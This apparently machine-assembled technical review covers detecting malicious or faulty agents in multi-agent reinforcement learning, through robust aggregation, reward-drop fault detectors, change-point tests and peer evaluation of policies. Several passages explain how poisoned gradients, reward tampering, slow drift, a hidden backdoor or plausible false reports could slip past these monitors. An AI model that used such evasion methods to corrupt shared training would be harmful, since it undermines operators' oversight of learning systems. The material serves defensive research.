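# Detecting malicious or faulty agents in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning from training curves and gradients

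## How agents train together and what a monitor can see

Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning trains several agents together. Each agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward and stores what it has learned in a neural network. The agents may send gradients to a central server, swap parameters with their neighbours, or act together in one simulated world and collect one team score. Sharing speeds up learning, but it also lets a single agent with a broken sensor, or one that an attacker controls, spoil what all the others learn. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect such an agent during training from its reward curve, the gradients or parameters it sends, or the actions it takes. How well this can work depends first on what the monitor can observe, which varies considerably between training arrangements.

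### Returns, policies and a noisy gradient

At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $s$, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The agent's policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes these probabilities. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. The return, $\mathcal R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, is the sum of the episode's rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward curve plots the return over the course of training.

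Training tries to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$. The exact gradient of $J$ would take an average over every possible trajectory, so the agent plays $B$ episodes with its current policy and averages over those. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, write this policy gradient estimator as

$$\widehat\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g(\tau_i\mid\theta),$$

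where, in the classic version that goes by the name REINFORCE,

$$g(\tau\mid\theta)=\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\,\Big[\mathcal R(\tau)-b\Big].$$

The first bracket is the direction in parameter space that would make the episode's actions more likely. The second is how well the episode went compared with a baseline $b$. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to repeat actions from episodes that did better than the baseline, and less likely to repeat those from episodes that did worse.

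The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong in any one batch. Chance affects the starting state, every action and every transition, and the return multiplies the contribution of every action in the episode, including actions that did not affect the outcome. Suppose each episode has one step, in which the policy picks action A or action B with probability one half each. Action A gives a reward of 11, action B gives 10, and the single parameter $\theta$ is the log-odds of A. The true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, an episode that picks A contributes 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, and an episode that picks B contributes −0.5 × 10 = −5. These average to 0.25, but their standard deviation is 5.25, which is 21 times the true gradient. Averaging over $B$ episodes divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt B$. With 25 episodes it is still 1.05, and a healthy agent would send an update with the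 wrong sign in about 35% of batches.

Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise. If the agent subtracts 10.5, the average return, both actions contribute exactly 0.25 and the noise is gone. In realistic problems nobody knows the average return from each state, so many algorithms train a second function, the critic, to estimate it. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes these actor-critic methods, in which the policy, called the actor, moves towards actions with a positive advantage, meaning actions that do better than the average for that state. A critic that is still learning removes only part of the noise.

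A monitor will see honest agents' gradients differ, sometimes a lot, even when the agents run the same policy in the same kind of environment. Fan and colleagues point out that attacks can hide inside this high variance. They add that, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the data change as the policy does, because the policy determines which trajectories the agent experiences. A gradient that is normal in round 10 may therefore look odd in round 500.

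### Three arrangements

The monitor is whoever watches the training and could raise an alarm. This may be a server operator, a neighbouring agent or the engineer who runs a simulator.

In federated reinforcement learning, each agent acts in its own copy of the environment. Fan and colleagues give the example of hospitals that each have too few admission records to learn a good treatment policy alone and may not share them. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to all $K$ agents. Each agent plays a batch of episodes, computes a gradient estimate and sends back that one vector. The server combines the $K$ vectors, updates the policy and starts the next round. In a common variant, the agents take several training steps locally and send new parameters instead of a gradient. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes that workflow for federated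 learning in general, where the server averages the parameters, weighting each participant by the amount of data it used.

The server receives $K$ vectors per round, which it can compare with each other, but no states, actions or rewards. It has to ask an agent for its return, and an agent that sends false gradients can send a false return too. In the set-up of Fan and colleagues, the server can make one independent check. It runs its own copy of the environment, so it can play the joint policy and see whether the return has fallen, though a fall would not show which agent caused it. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server cannot track its communication history with any agent, so it cannot accumulate evidence against an agent over many rounds. Qi and colleagues mention encryption on top of the averaging, and where encryption lets the server read only the combined result, the server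 cannot compare individual updates.

Some systems have no server at all. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, studied agents that act in one environment and sit at the nodes of a communication network. Each has its own reward function, which only it observes, and the common aim is to maximise the average return across the network. Each agent $i$ keeps a critic with parameters $\omega^i$. It adjusts the critic with its own reward, sends the result $\tilde\omega^i$ to its neighbours, and then forms a weighted average of its own parameters and those it received:

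$$\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\omega^j .$$

Each agent updates its own policy with the critic's help and never transmits it. Agents share critic parameters with their neighbours, and repeatedly averaging these parameters spreads information about everyone's rewards through the network without sending the rewards themselves. An agent that wants to monitor its neighbours can inspect the critic parameters they send, but not their rewards or policies. It receives everyone's messages only if it has a direct link to every other agent. Zhang and colleagues also let every agent observe the global state and everyone's actions, which is a strong assumption for, say, vehicles spread over a city.

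A cooperative team acts in one environment and receives one reward. In the formal model in Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), each agent chooses an action at every step from its own observation history and then receives a new observation, while the team receives a single reward $R(s,\mathbf a)$ that depends on the state and the joint action $\mathbf a$. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) defines the cooperative setting as one in which all agents have identical reward functions. Most teams learn by centralised training for decentralised execution, where the algorithm may train on any information that will be unavailable during execution. Amato's examples are the other agents' policies, their network parameters and a joint value estimate. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in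 Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) adds the global state and the other agents' actions. This is feasible because such training typically takes place in a simulator, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The engineer who runs that simulator can therefore record almost everything, but there is no separate return for each agent. All the agents share one reward curve, so a drop looks the same for malicious or faulty agents as for normal ones.

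| What the monitor wants | Federated, with a server | Network of neighbours | Cooperative team in a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Only what agents report, plus the server's own test of the joint policy | Each agent knows only its own | One curve for the whole team |
| Updates | One vector per agent per round, unless encryption hides it | Critic parameters, from direct neighbours only | All |
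| Policy parameters | The joint policy, and local versions where agents send parameters | Private | All |
| States and actions | Private | Open to all in the model of Zhang and colleagues | All |
| What stays hidden | States, actions, true rewards | Rewards and policies | No individual reward exists |

### Faults, poisoning and the Byzantine model

Agents can go wrong by accident or through deliberate poisoning. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lists crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels among the accidental causes. An attacker, unlike a fault, has a goal and may adapt to the monitor, but faults can be at least as harmful. Fan and colleagues trained ten agents on a simulated running robot and made three of them bad in one of three ways. The bad agents sent random vectors, took random actions instead of following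 the policy (to imitate a hardware failure), or sent the correct gradient multiplied by −2.5 (to imitate an attack). In each case, two federated algorithms without protection did worse than a single agent training alone. Only the simulated hardware failure stopped them from learning at all.

That condition also illustrates the difference between corrupted data and corrupted updates. The agents that acted at random computed their gradients with the right formula, but from trajectories that the shared policy would not have produced. An attacker can get a similar effect by tampering with an agent's surroundings. In *Towards Secure Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Zhen and colleagues describe attacks that alter observations, flip rewards at chosen moments, place obstacles in the environment or add noise to actions. An agent that learns under such conditions sends a correctly computed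 gradient based on falsified experience. The sign-flipping agents, in contrast, learn from sound experience but corrupt the gradient before sending it.

How abnormal an update can look depends on whether the attacker poisons the experience or the update itself. Fan and colleagues rely on a known upper bound on the length of $g(\tau\mid\theta)$. The bound depends on the length of the episode, the largest possible reward, the baseline and how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. It holds for any trajectory, so poisoned experience cannot push a gradient past it as long as the rewards stay within their normal range. An update that the agent falsifies directly can have any length. A monitor with access to raw experience might detect poisoned data, but it would miss an agent that acts well and then sends a false vector.

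The Byzantine model drops all of these distinctions. It takes its name from the Byzantine generals problem, a 1982 puzzle by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about reaching agreement when some participants are traitors. In training, the model allows a fraction $\alpha$ of the agents to send any vector, while the others follow the protocol. Yin and colleagues let the Byzantine participants know the whole system and collude. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) also lets them know the vectors that the others propose. Fan and colleagues let an agent be Byzantine in some rounds and not in others. Most work keeps $\alpha$ below one half, because if half of the agents sent one vector and half another, the server could not tell from the vectors which half to trust.

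A guarantee against arbitrary vectors covers both broken sensors and poisoned rewards, because the affected agent still sends some vector in either case. But the guarantee has to hold against the worst possible sender, even if the actual problem is a loose cable. Proofs in this model also usually assume that the honest agents resemble each other. An honest agent in an unusual environment, such as a hospital with much older patients, may send updates that differ from the rest for legitimate reasons. Fan and colleagues assume identical environments and name this as a limitation of their work.

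### Five updates, one of them wild

Zheng and colleagues divide defence against attacks into preventing, detecting, locating and mitigating. Detection here means deciding that something is wrong in training. Attribution means deciding which agent is responsible, and roughly matches what they call locating. Robust aggregation is a form of mitigation. The server combines the updates in a way that limits the effect of a minority of bad ones, and may never identify the agents that sent them. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. For example, testing the joint policy and finding that its return has collapsed detects a problem without showing which agent caused it. FedPG-BR, the gradient filter of Fan and colleagues, limits the harm by discarding the updates of particular agents, which also identifies those agents as suspects.

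In a simple example, the policy has one parameter. Four honest agents send the updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.05. A fifth agent sends −12.

The mean of all five updates is −1.56, so the policy moves in the wrong direction, and by a larger step than the honest agents would have taken in the right one. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server uses any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine agent can make the result equal any vector $U$. With a plain mean of five updates, the agent sends $5U$ minus the sum of the other four, so to force a result of −5 here it would send −25 − 4.2 = −29.2. Averaging with one's neighbours is also a weighted sum, so removing the central controller removes one target but leaves the averaging step open to the same attack. This is hard to reconcile with the statement of Zhang and colleagues that their networked algorithms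 are robust against malicious attacks.

The median of the five updates is 1.0. Blanchard and colleagues note that if fewer than half of the values are bad, the median lies between values that correct agents sent. Here, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the fifth agent sends.

To compute the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values, removes a share $\beta$ of them from each end, and averages the rest. With $\beta$ = 0.2 it removes one value from each end and gets (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3, about 0.97. Whatever the fifth agent sends, the result stays between 0.97 and 1.13. The server removed the −12, but it also removed an honest agent's 1.3, so having a value trimmed is no evidence against an agent. The server also has to trim enough values. If two agents sent −12, removing one value from each end would leave one −12 in the average.

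None of these three results shows which agent is at fault. To find out, the server can measure how far each update lies from the median. The honest agents' updates are at distances 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the fifth agent's is at 13.

| | Fifth agent sends −12 | Fifth agent sends 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.56 | 0.98 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean ($\beta$ = 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fifth agent's distance from the median | 13 | 0.3 |
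| Largest distance of an honest agent | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the right-hand column, the update of 0.7 is exactly as far from the median as the honest update of 1.3, so no distance threshold can flag it without also flagging the honest one. It lowers the mean only slightly, from 1.05 to 0.98, but a bias in the same direction every round adds up. Yin and colleagues observed that moderate values from a few Byzantine machines are hard to detect and can still reduce performance significantly.

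Real updates have thousands or millions of coordinates. Yin and colleagues define the median and trimmed mean coordinate by coordinate, which is cheap and can give odd answers. If three agents send (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), the coordinate-wise median is (0,0,0), and the policy does not move at all. The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates,

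$$\arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z-u_i\rVert ,$$

which gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for these three, and for single numbers it coincides with the ordinary median. Squaring the distances in the formula turns the answer back into the mean. That is one way to understand why the mean is so fragile: the square gives a remote update a pull that grows with its remoteness.

Robustness alone is a poor goal, in any case. Yin and colleagues remark that a server which always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine agents and useless. They also derived a limit on what any rule can achieve. With $m$ agents and $n$ data points each, the error cannot fall below the order of

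$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big).$$

Adding agents shrinks only the second term, while collecting more data per agent shrinks both. With 100 agents, 10 of them Byzantine, the two terms are equal (ignoring constants), and if the Byzantine share stays the same, adding more agents helps less and less. The result applies to strongly convex losses and fixed data, and reinforcement learning has neither, so it is only a guide here. It does agree with the toy calculation above, in which noise from honest agents makes a bad agent harder to detect and longer batches reduce that noise.

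### Scoring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad agents it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest agents it flags. Suppose a detector flags every agent more than 0.25 from the median. In the group of five agents where one sends −12, it flags that bad agent and also the honest agent at 1.3, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 25%. A threshold of 1 would flag only the agent sending −12, but it would miss the bad agent that sends 0.7.

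A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. If a detector flags 1% of honest agents in each round, and the rounds are independent, an honest agent has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 rounds. The number of honest agents also matters. Suppose one of 100 agents is bad, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% per round. It will then average 0.9 correct flags and 0.99 wrong ones per round, so slightly more than half of its flags will fall on honest agents.

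Detection delay is the number of rounds (or episodes) between when an agent turns bad and when the detector flags it. It trades off against false alarms. Suppose again that the detector flags 1% of honest agents per round and that the rounds are independent. A server that excludes an agent at the first flag has about a 3% chance of wrongly excluding a given honest agent within three rounds. If it waits for three flags in a row, that chance falls to one in a million, but it accepts at least three bad updates. The harm from those updates depends on the aggregation rule. They may do little harm if the server uses a median, but with a plain mean, a Byzantine agent can set the parameters to any values it chooses in one round, so a detector that needs even one round to react is too late.

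## Fault-injection experiments that watch for drops in reward

An agent that breaks during training usually starts to earn less reward, so the simplest detector monitors each agent's return and raises an alarm when it falls. Researchers test such detectors by fault injection, which means corrupting a working system on purpose, so that they know where and when each fault occurs. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) injected hardware faults into federated reinforcement learning systems. Hardware faults are a favourable case for reward monitoring because they don't involve an agent falsifying its results or adapting to the monitor.

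### Flipped bits in mazes and drones

Wan and colleagues simulated transient faults, in which a brief disturbance turns a stored or transmitted 0 into a 1, or the reverse. They flipped random bits in the memory that holds the networks' weights and intermediate values, and in the parameters sent between the agents and the server. They began with a single bit and then raised the bit error rate, the share of bits that flip. They cite rates above $10^{-2}$ for low-voltage memory and for weak wireless links, whereas conventional computing typically requires a rate below $10^{-15}$.

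In the first task, GridWorld, twelve agents learn to cross mazes of 10 × 10 cells. Each agent sees only the four cells around it. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle, 0.1 for a step towards the goal and −0.1 for a step away. In the second task, four simulated drones steer by camera, with no destination, and try to avoid a collision for as long as they can. Wan and colleagues injected the faults while the drones fine-tuned a policy they had learned offline. The team repeated each GridWorld injection 1,000 times and each drone injection 100 times.

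After each episode, the agents send their parameters to the server, which mixes them. Agent $i$ gets back

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\theta_i+\frac{1-\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j ,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. During training, $\alpha$ moves towards $1/n$, at which point all agents receive the same plain average.

The main result was that faults in the server did more harm than faults in an agent, because averaging dilutes one agent's error but passes a server error on to every agent. Adding agents increased the dilution, and the federated systems withstood faults better than a single agent training alone. Early faults at low rates had no effect, while late faults at high rates could destroy what the agents had learned. Bit flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, because most weights are small and a single flip to 1 can make a weight huge.

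Two other findings suggest that a real fault may cause no drop in reward, or only a temporary one. Some low-rate faults slightly raised the success rate, perhaps because a little noise helps a policy generalise. And when Wan and colleagues injected faults at episode 900, near the end of GridWorld training, the system recovered by itself if training continued long enough. They also argue for watching reward instead of comparing bits, because an operator has little reason to act on a fault that does no damage.

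### The reward-drop rule

The rule has two settings, a percentage $p$ and a number of episodes $k$.

1. The monitor follows each agent's cumulative reward per episode.
2. If any agent's reward is down by more than $p$% for $k$ consecutive episodes, the monitor declares a fault.
3. If only one agent's reward has dropped, the monitor blames that agent. If more than half of the agents have dropped, it blames the server.
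4. To repair an agent, the system copies saved weights from the server to it. To repair the server, it returns the server to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that the server refreshes every five communication intervals.
5. If rewards are back to normal after another $k$ episodes, the monitor concludes that the fault was transient and has gone.

Wan and colleagues set $p$ to 25 in both tasks, and $k$ to 50 in GridWorld and 200 for the drones. With this scheme, the GridWorld success rate stayed above 96% and the drones flew more than 712 metres before colliding, both close to the results without faults.

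Those two figures are for training, while the paper's best-known numbers, a 3.3-fold gain in GridWorld success and a 1.4-fold gain in flight distance, are for using the policy after training and come from a different check. Before deployment, the system records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and widens that range by 10%. During use, it skips calculations that involve any weight outside the range. This check does not use reward, so the 3.3-fold gain is no evidence for the reward-drop rule. The combined protection has a runtime overhead below 2.7%. Triplicating the hardware, a standard safeguard, would cut the flight distance of one small drone by 87.8% compared with this scheme, because of the added mass and power use.

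Wan and colleagues report the agents' final performance in the training experiment, but not how often the rule raised a false alarm or flagged the wrong party. This is a large gap in a test of detection. Good final performance doesn't show that either error was rare, because the system can also recover without help.

The attribution step looks fragile in theory too. With twelve agents, it doesn't cover cases where the rewards of two to six agents drop, so it would miss two agents that fail at once. It also depends on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a faulty agent keeps half of its own error after mixing and each of the other eleven receives about 4.5% of it, so the faulty agent's curve should stand out. Once $\alpha$ reaches 1/12, every agent receives 8.3% of the error. If the error is large enough to reduce reward, all twelve curves may drop together, and the rule will attribute the fault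 to the server.

### False alarms and delay

Honest agents have bad episodes too. Even at the 96% success rate that Wan and colleagues treat as convergence, an agent fails in up to 4% of its episodes, and hitting an obstacle costs far more than a quarter of a good return. Exploration adds more failures. Suppose, then, that an honest agent shows a large enough drop in 10% of episodes by chance, and that episodes are independent. A false alarm begins wherever $k$ bad episodes follow a normal one, which has probability $0.9\times0.1^k$. Twelve agents over 1,000 episodes should therefore produce about

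$$12\times 1000\times 0.9\times 0.1^{k}$$

false alarms, or about 11 at $k=3$ and 0.1 at $k=5$. On these numbers, $k=5$ would be plenty, and the 50 that Wan and colleagues used in GridWorld would be absurdly cautious.

But returns in training are not independent, because an agent's policy changes only a little from one episode to the next. An agent that has drifted into a poor policy therefore tends to have several bad episodes in a row. Suppose bad episodes still make up 10% of the total, but after each bad one there is a 90% chance that the next is bad too. The twelve agents then have about 120 runs of bad episodes between them, and each run lasts ten episodes on average.

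| Episodes in a row ($k$) | False alarms if episodes are independent | False alarms if slumps average ten episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 98 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 79 |
| 50 | practically none | 0.7 |

When slumps persist, raising $k$ from 3 to 5 hardly helps, and even $k=50$ leaves a fair chance of a false alarm. This may be why Wan and colleagues needed such large values, though they say only that they fitted the settings to each task. Returns also correlate across agents because the agents share a policy, so a single unlucky joint update could lower more than half of the curves at once and cause the monitor to flag a working server as faulty.

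A large $k$ delays the alarm by at least $k$ episodes. In a run of 1,000 episodes, $k=50$ delays it by at least a twentieth of the training, and checking that the repair worked takes as long again. The delay may also spoil the repair, because the last checkpoint may already contain the fault. If agents communicate after every episode, the server refreshes its checkpoint ten times during those 50 episodes. Wan and colleagues do not mention keeping older checkpoints or pausing the refresh while rewards are low. Their agents did recover, but this could be partly due to the self-healing they observed elsewhere.

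### Change-point detectors on reward curves

A change-point detector tests whether recent returns come from a different distribution than earlier ones, which is less crude than checking for a fixed percentage drop over a fixed number of episodes. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran three such detectors on a task in which a speaker agent tells a listener agent which landmark to approach. Training lasted 40,000 episodes, and the task changed at episode 20,000. In one scenario the landmarks changed colour, and in the other the reward moved to the landmark farthest from the original goal. No agent was faulty and the two agents shared one reward, so the experiment tests only whether a change can be detected, not whether it can be traced to a particular agent.

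All three detectors use the same statistical test. It compares the last ten values with a sample of slightly older ones and computes $D$, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which lies between 0 and 1. At the settings in the experiment, the alarm sounds when

$$D>\sqrt{\frac{-\ln 0.0002}{10}}\approx 0.92 ,$$

so the two sets of values must barely overlap. The first detector applies the test to raw returns, and the second to an average over the last eight episodes, $\bar R_e$. The third, which Saberi Khomami and Vassileva propose under the name Patterns of Past Rewards (PPR), tracks how abruptly that average moves,

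$$V_e=\tfrac23\big(\bar R_e-\bar R_{e-1}\big)^2+\tfrac13 V_{e-1},$$

and applies the test to $V_e$. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Detector | Delay after reward change (episodes) | Alarms before reward change | Delay after colour change (episodes) | Alarms before colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 |
| Eight-episode average | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
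| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 262 | 8.3 |

Raw returns are so noisy that old and new values nearly always overlap, and the detector missed the change in two runs out of three. Averaging reduces the noise but makes successive values correlated, because consecutive averages share seven of their eight episodes. The averages therefore drift smoothly, and ten in a row can easily lie above or below all the older ones. This caused about one false alarm every 67 episodes. At that rate, chance alone would produce a first alarm roughly as soon as the ones seen 52 and 104 episodes after the change, so they are probably very weak evidence that the detector is fast.

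PPR did better than chance. Before the change it raised an alarm only every 1,900 to 2,400 episodes, and afterwards the first alarm came within about 260 episodes. But it raised 12 alarms in the 20,000 episodes after the reward change, against 10.7 in the 20,000 before, so an operator would have trouble telling from the alarms when the reward changed. PPR is also sensitive to its settings. In the colour-change runs, averaging over ten episodes instead of eight lengthened the delay to 1,100 episodes, and raising the factor from ⅔ to 1 made the detector miss the change in all three runs. These comparisons used the same three random seeds as the main colour-change result, so the chosen settings may do worse on new runs.

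In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tested whether reward can identify bad agents, but only after training. The agents were traffic lights in simulated grids of 25 and 100 intersections, and Murimi corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of them. One baseline ranked the agents by cumulative reward and flagged the lowest. Its AUC was 0.500 under all four attacks on both grids. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random bad agent a higher suspicion score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

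Congestion that spreads from one intersection may lower the reward at another, as Murimi notes, which could explain a poor score. But a score of exactly 0.500 in every condition is odd, given that random flagging scored 0.523 on the small grid and 0.497 on the large one. A detector scores exactly 0.5 when it rates every agent the same, which would happen if the simulator credited one global reward to all of them. Murimi does not explain the figure, so it is weak evidence about individual reward curves.

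### What a healthy curve can hide

Reward monitoring can also fail without any noise. If an agent's return shrinks by 1% per episode and the monitor compares each return with the average of the previous ten, the measured drop never exceeds about 5%. A 25% threshold would therefore never trigger an alarm, even though the agent loses 63% of its return over 100 episodes. Comparing with a fixed early level would catch this after about 29 episodes (plus $k$), but it would also flag honest agents whose environment became harder. Because the alarm requires $k$ consecutive bad episodes, an agent can also avoid detection at $k=50$ by performing badly in only 49 of every 50 episodes.

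The monitor also needs the returns, and in federated training it has to get them from the agents. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) also relies on self-reports, but its participants jointly train an image classifier and report their loss, a measure of error, instead of a return. The server flags a participant whose reported loss jumps from one round to the next or stalls at a high level, and gives its updates less weight for several rounds. In a test with five participants, one of which misreported its loss, the final accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.41 under plain averaging.

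This is weak support for trusting reports, because Bhaskar and colleagues did not test a participant that sends a poisoned update with a plausible loss, which is the obvious way to evade the check. They also do not explain the 0.41. Plain averaging ignores the reported loss, so a false report alone should not lower accuracy.

An attacker in federated reinforcement learning may not need to report a false return. The sign-flipping agents in Fan and colleagues' experiments corrupted only their gradients, so in identical environments their returns should look like those of the honest agents. If the attack works, all the curves fall together and the reward-drop rule identifies the server as the source of the fault. To avoid relying on false reports, the server has to test policies itself or have other agents test them.

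Some failures don't lower the reward. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to attack simulated computer networks and recorded internal diagnostics alongside the reward, including the agent's estimate of each action's value, the error in those estimates, and the experiences it replayed most often. They report that these diagnostics revealed unstable learning, and policies that settled too early on a few actions, well before overall performance did. They also warn that an agent can collect reward by repeating trivial actions, such as connecting to the same service, without getting any further into the network. Its reward curve then rises even though it isn't learning the task. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, could also leave the curve unchanged as long as the trigger doesn't occur in training.

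The study supports looking beyond reward, but it does not show that internal diagnostics can identify a bad agent in a group. Its experiments used only single agents, and the failures came from the learning process, not from faults or sabotage. The diagnostics also require access to the agent's internals, which a federated server lacks.

### The claim that poisoned training has a distinctive curve

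Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) are more optimistic about learning curves. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, they write that poisoned training shows "distinctive convergence patterns" and that monitoring loss and reward can therefore detect attacks during training. The entry is a few lines in a very long catalogue of threats. It cites four references but contains no data or experiment, and it does not describe the patterns.

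How Nguyen and colleagues compiled the catalogue is another reason for caution. They prompted a generative AI model to propose threats, and a certified practitioner then reviewed them for plausibility and accuracy. The literature search for each threat was still under way when they published. They also acknowledge most of the difficulties above in the entry: slow poisoning can hide in the noise, and combining the curves of several agents can hide the one under attack.

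The experiments so far do not show one recognisable pattern. The three kinds of bad agent that Fan and colleagues tried did not all affect learning in the same way, and some of the bit flips in *FRL-FI* slightly improved the policy. An unpoisoned run can also stall or collapse through bad luck or poor settings.

We can call a curve distinctive only if we know how much healthy curves vary, and that information is often missing. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, calls determining convergence a difficult and open problem. It finds that papers often don't report or justify how long they trained, or show that the policy had converged, and it recommends including measures of how much training varies. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva did plot their changed runs against matched runs without a change. The two curves soon separated after the reward change but differed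 only slightly after the colour change, even though the speaker and listener had to learn a new code.

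## Experiments that test each agent's policy instead of trusting its reports

Testing policies means the reward-drop rule no longer has to rely on self-reports, because anyone with an agent's parameters and a suitable environment can run its policy for some episodes and measure the return. The tester must still be honest, and the environment must be one where a good policy earns a good return.

### Agents that test each other

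*Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021) presents a defence called ComA-FedRL (communication-adaptive federated reinforcement learning), in which the agents test each other. Each agent trains in its own environment and sends its policy parameters to a server, which mixes them with the formula that Wan and colleagues later used in *FRL-FI*. The aim is a single policy that does well in every environment.

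1. The agents first train alone, and the server mixes nothing. This phase takes up 600 of the 1,000 episodes in a maze task and 1,000 of the 4,000 in a drone task.
2. Every eight episodes during this phase, the server sends each agent's policy to another agent, chosen at random. That agent runs the policy in its own environment and reports the return.
3. At the end of the phase, the server averages the returns that each policy has collected and compares the average with a threshold.
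4. Agents above the threshold communicate with the server often. Agents below it are possible adversaries and communicate rarely.
5. The server repeats the evaluation during the rest of training. If a suspect falls below the threshold again, the server doubles its communication interval. If it rises above, it goes back to the short interval.

The method assumes that the tasks are related, so that an honest agent's policy does better than a random one in another agent's environment. An adversary's policy should do badly there.

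The maze and drone tasks were like those Wan and colleagues used, with twelve agents in the mazes and four drones in different buildings. In each task, one adversary sent random parameters, a policy trained to earn as little as possible, or parameters designed to cancel what the honest agents had learned. Anwar and Raychowdhury call this last attack AdAMInG. The adversary also lied as an evaluator, reporting a return of −1 for every policy it received.

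In the mazes, with the adversary's parameters about as large as everyone else's, AdAMInG reduced the honest agents' success rate by 98% under plain mixing. The other two attacks did roughly half as much damage. With ComA-FedRL, the loss was below 10%. The drone results give the average distance that the honest drones flew before a crash, in metres:

| | AdAMInG | Policy with reversed goal | Random parameters | No adversary |
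|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 6 | 1,076 | 1,098 | 1,137 |
| ComA-FedRL | 1,042 | 1,028 | 1,134 | 1,156 |

Only the AdAMInG column is much of a test of the defence, because the other two attacks barely hurt the drones. Part of the recovery may also come from the long phase in which the drones train alone and no adversary can harm them. A comparison with agents that train alone throughout would have helped to check this, but Anwar and Raychowdhury do not report one.

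The method deliberately gives no final verdict on any agent, because a low score doesn't prove that an agent is an adversary, and an adversary can pretend to be honest. In the maze runs with random parameters, the server wrongly flagged one honest agent at first and later cleared it. A rule that expelled agents at their first low score would have permanently removed that agent.

The longer intervals still offer protection. Suppose honest agents communicate every 8 episodes, while a suspect starts at 16 and its interval doubles after each contact. Over 400 episodes, the suspect contributes 4 times and an honest agent 50 times. But the server takes a weighted average, so a single contribution with very large parameters could do a lot of damage. The published algorithm also re-evaluates agents only in episodes when all of them communicate, so doubling one suspect's interval makes re-evaluation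 rarer for every agent, including an honest one waiting to be cleared.

### A server that weights policies by their returns

In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) had the server test each agent's policy, though they focused mainly on the attack. Their attacker controls one agent and changes the rewards it learns from, within a fixed budget, so that training moves its policy towards lower returns. The attacker does not know the rules of the environment or see the other agents' data.

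Ma and colleagues ran experiments on several tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated robot run. In each experiment, all agents worked on the same task. Training lasted 200 rounds. In each round, every agent took 50 local training steps, the server averaged the resulting policies, and the researchers measured the joint policy over 100 test episodes. The agents learned with a basic policy gradient method, similar to REINFORCE, or with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy moves in one update.

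One attacker among three or four agents was enough to lower the joint policy's return. With the basic method, the damage was obvious in pole balancing and slight in a related task, the inverted pendulum. The damage was larger with PPO, while random changes to the rewards did little. Groups of three or four were the largest that a single attacker could spoil with the basic method at that attack budget. The share of attackers mattered more than group size, since a fixed share succeeded in pole balancing in groups of 4 to 100. With a budget 100 times larger, one attacker could spoil the training of 100 agents.

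In the defence, which Ma and colleagues describe in an appendix, the server runs each submitted policy and records its average return per episode, $\bar r_i$. It then gives the policy the weight

$$c_i=\frac{\bar r_i}{\sum_j \bar r_j}$$

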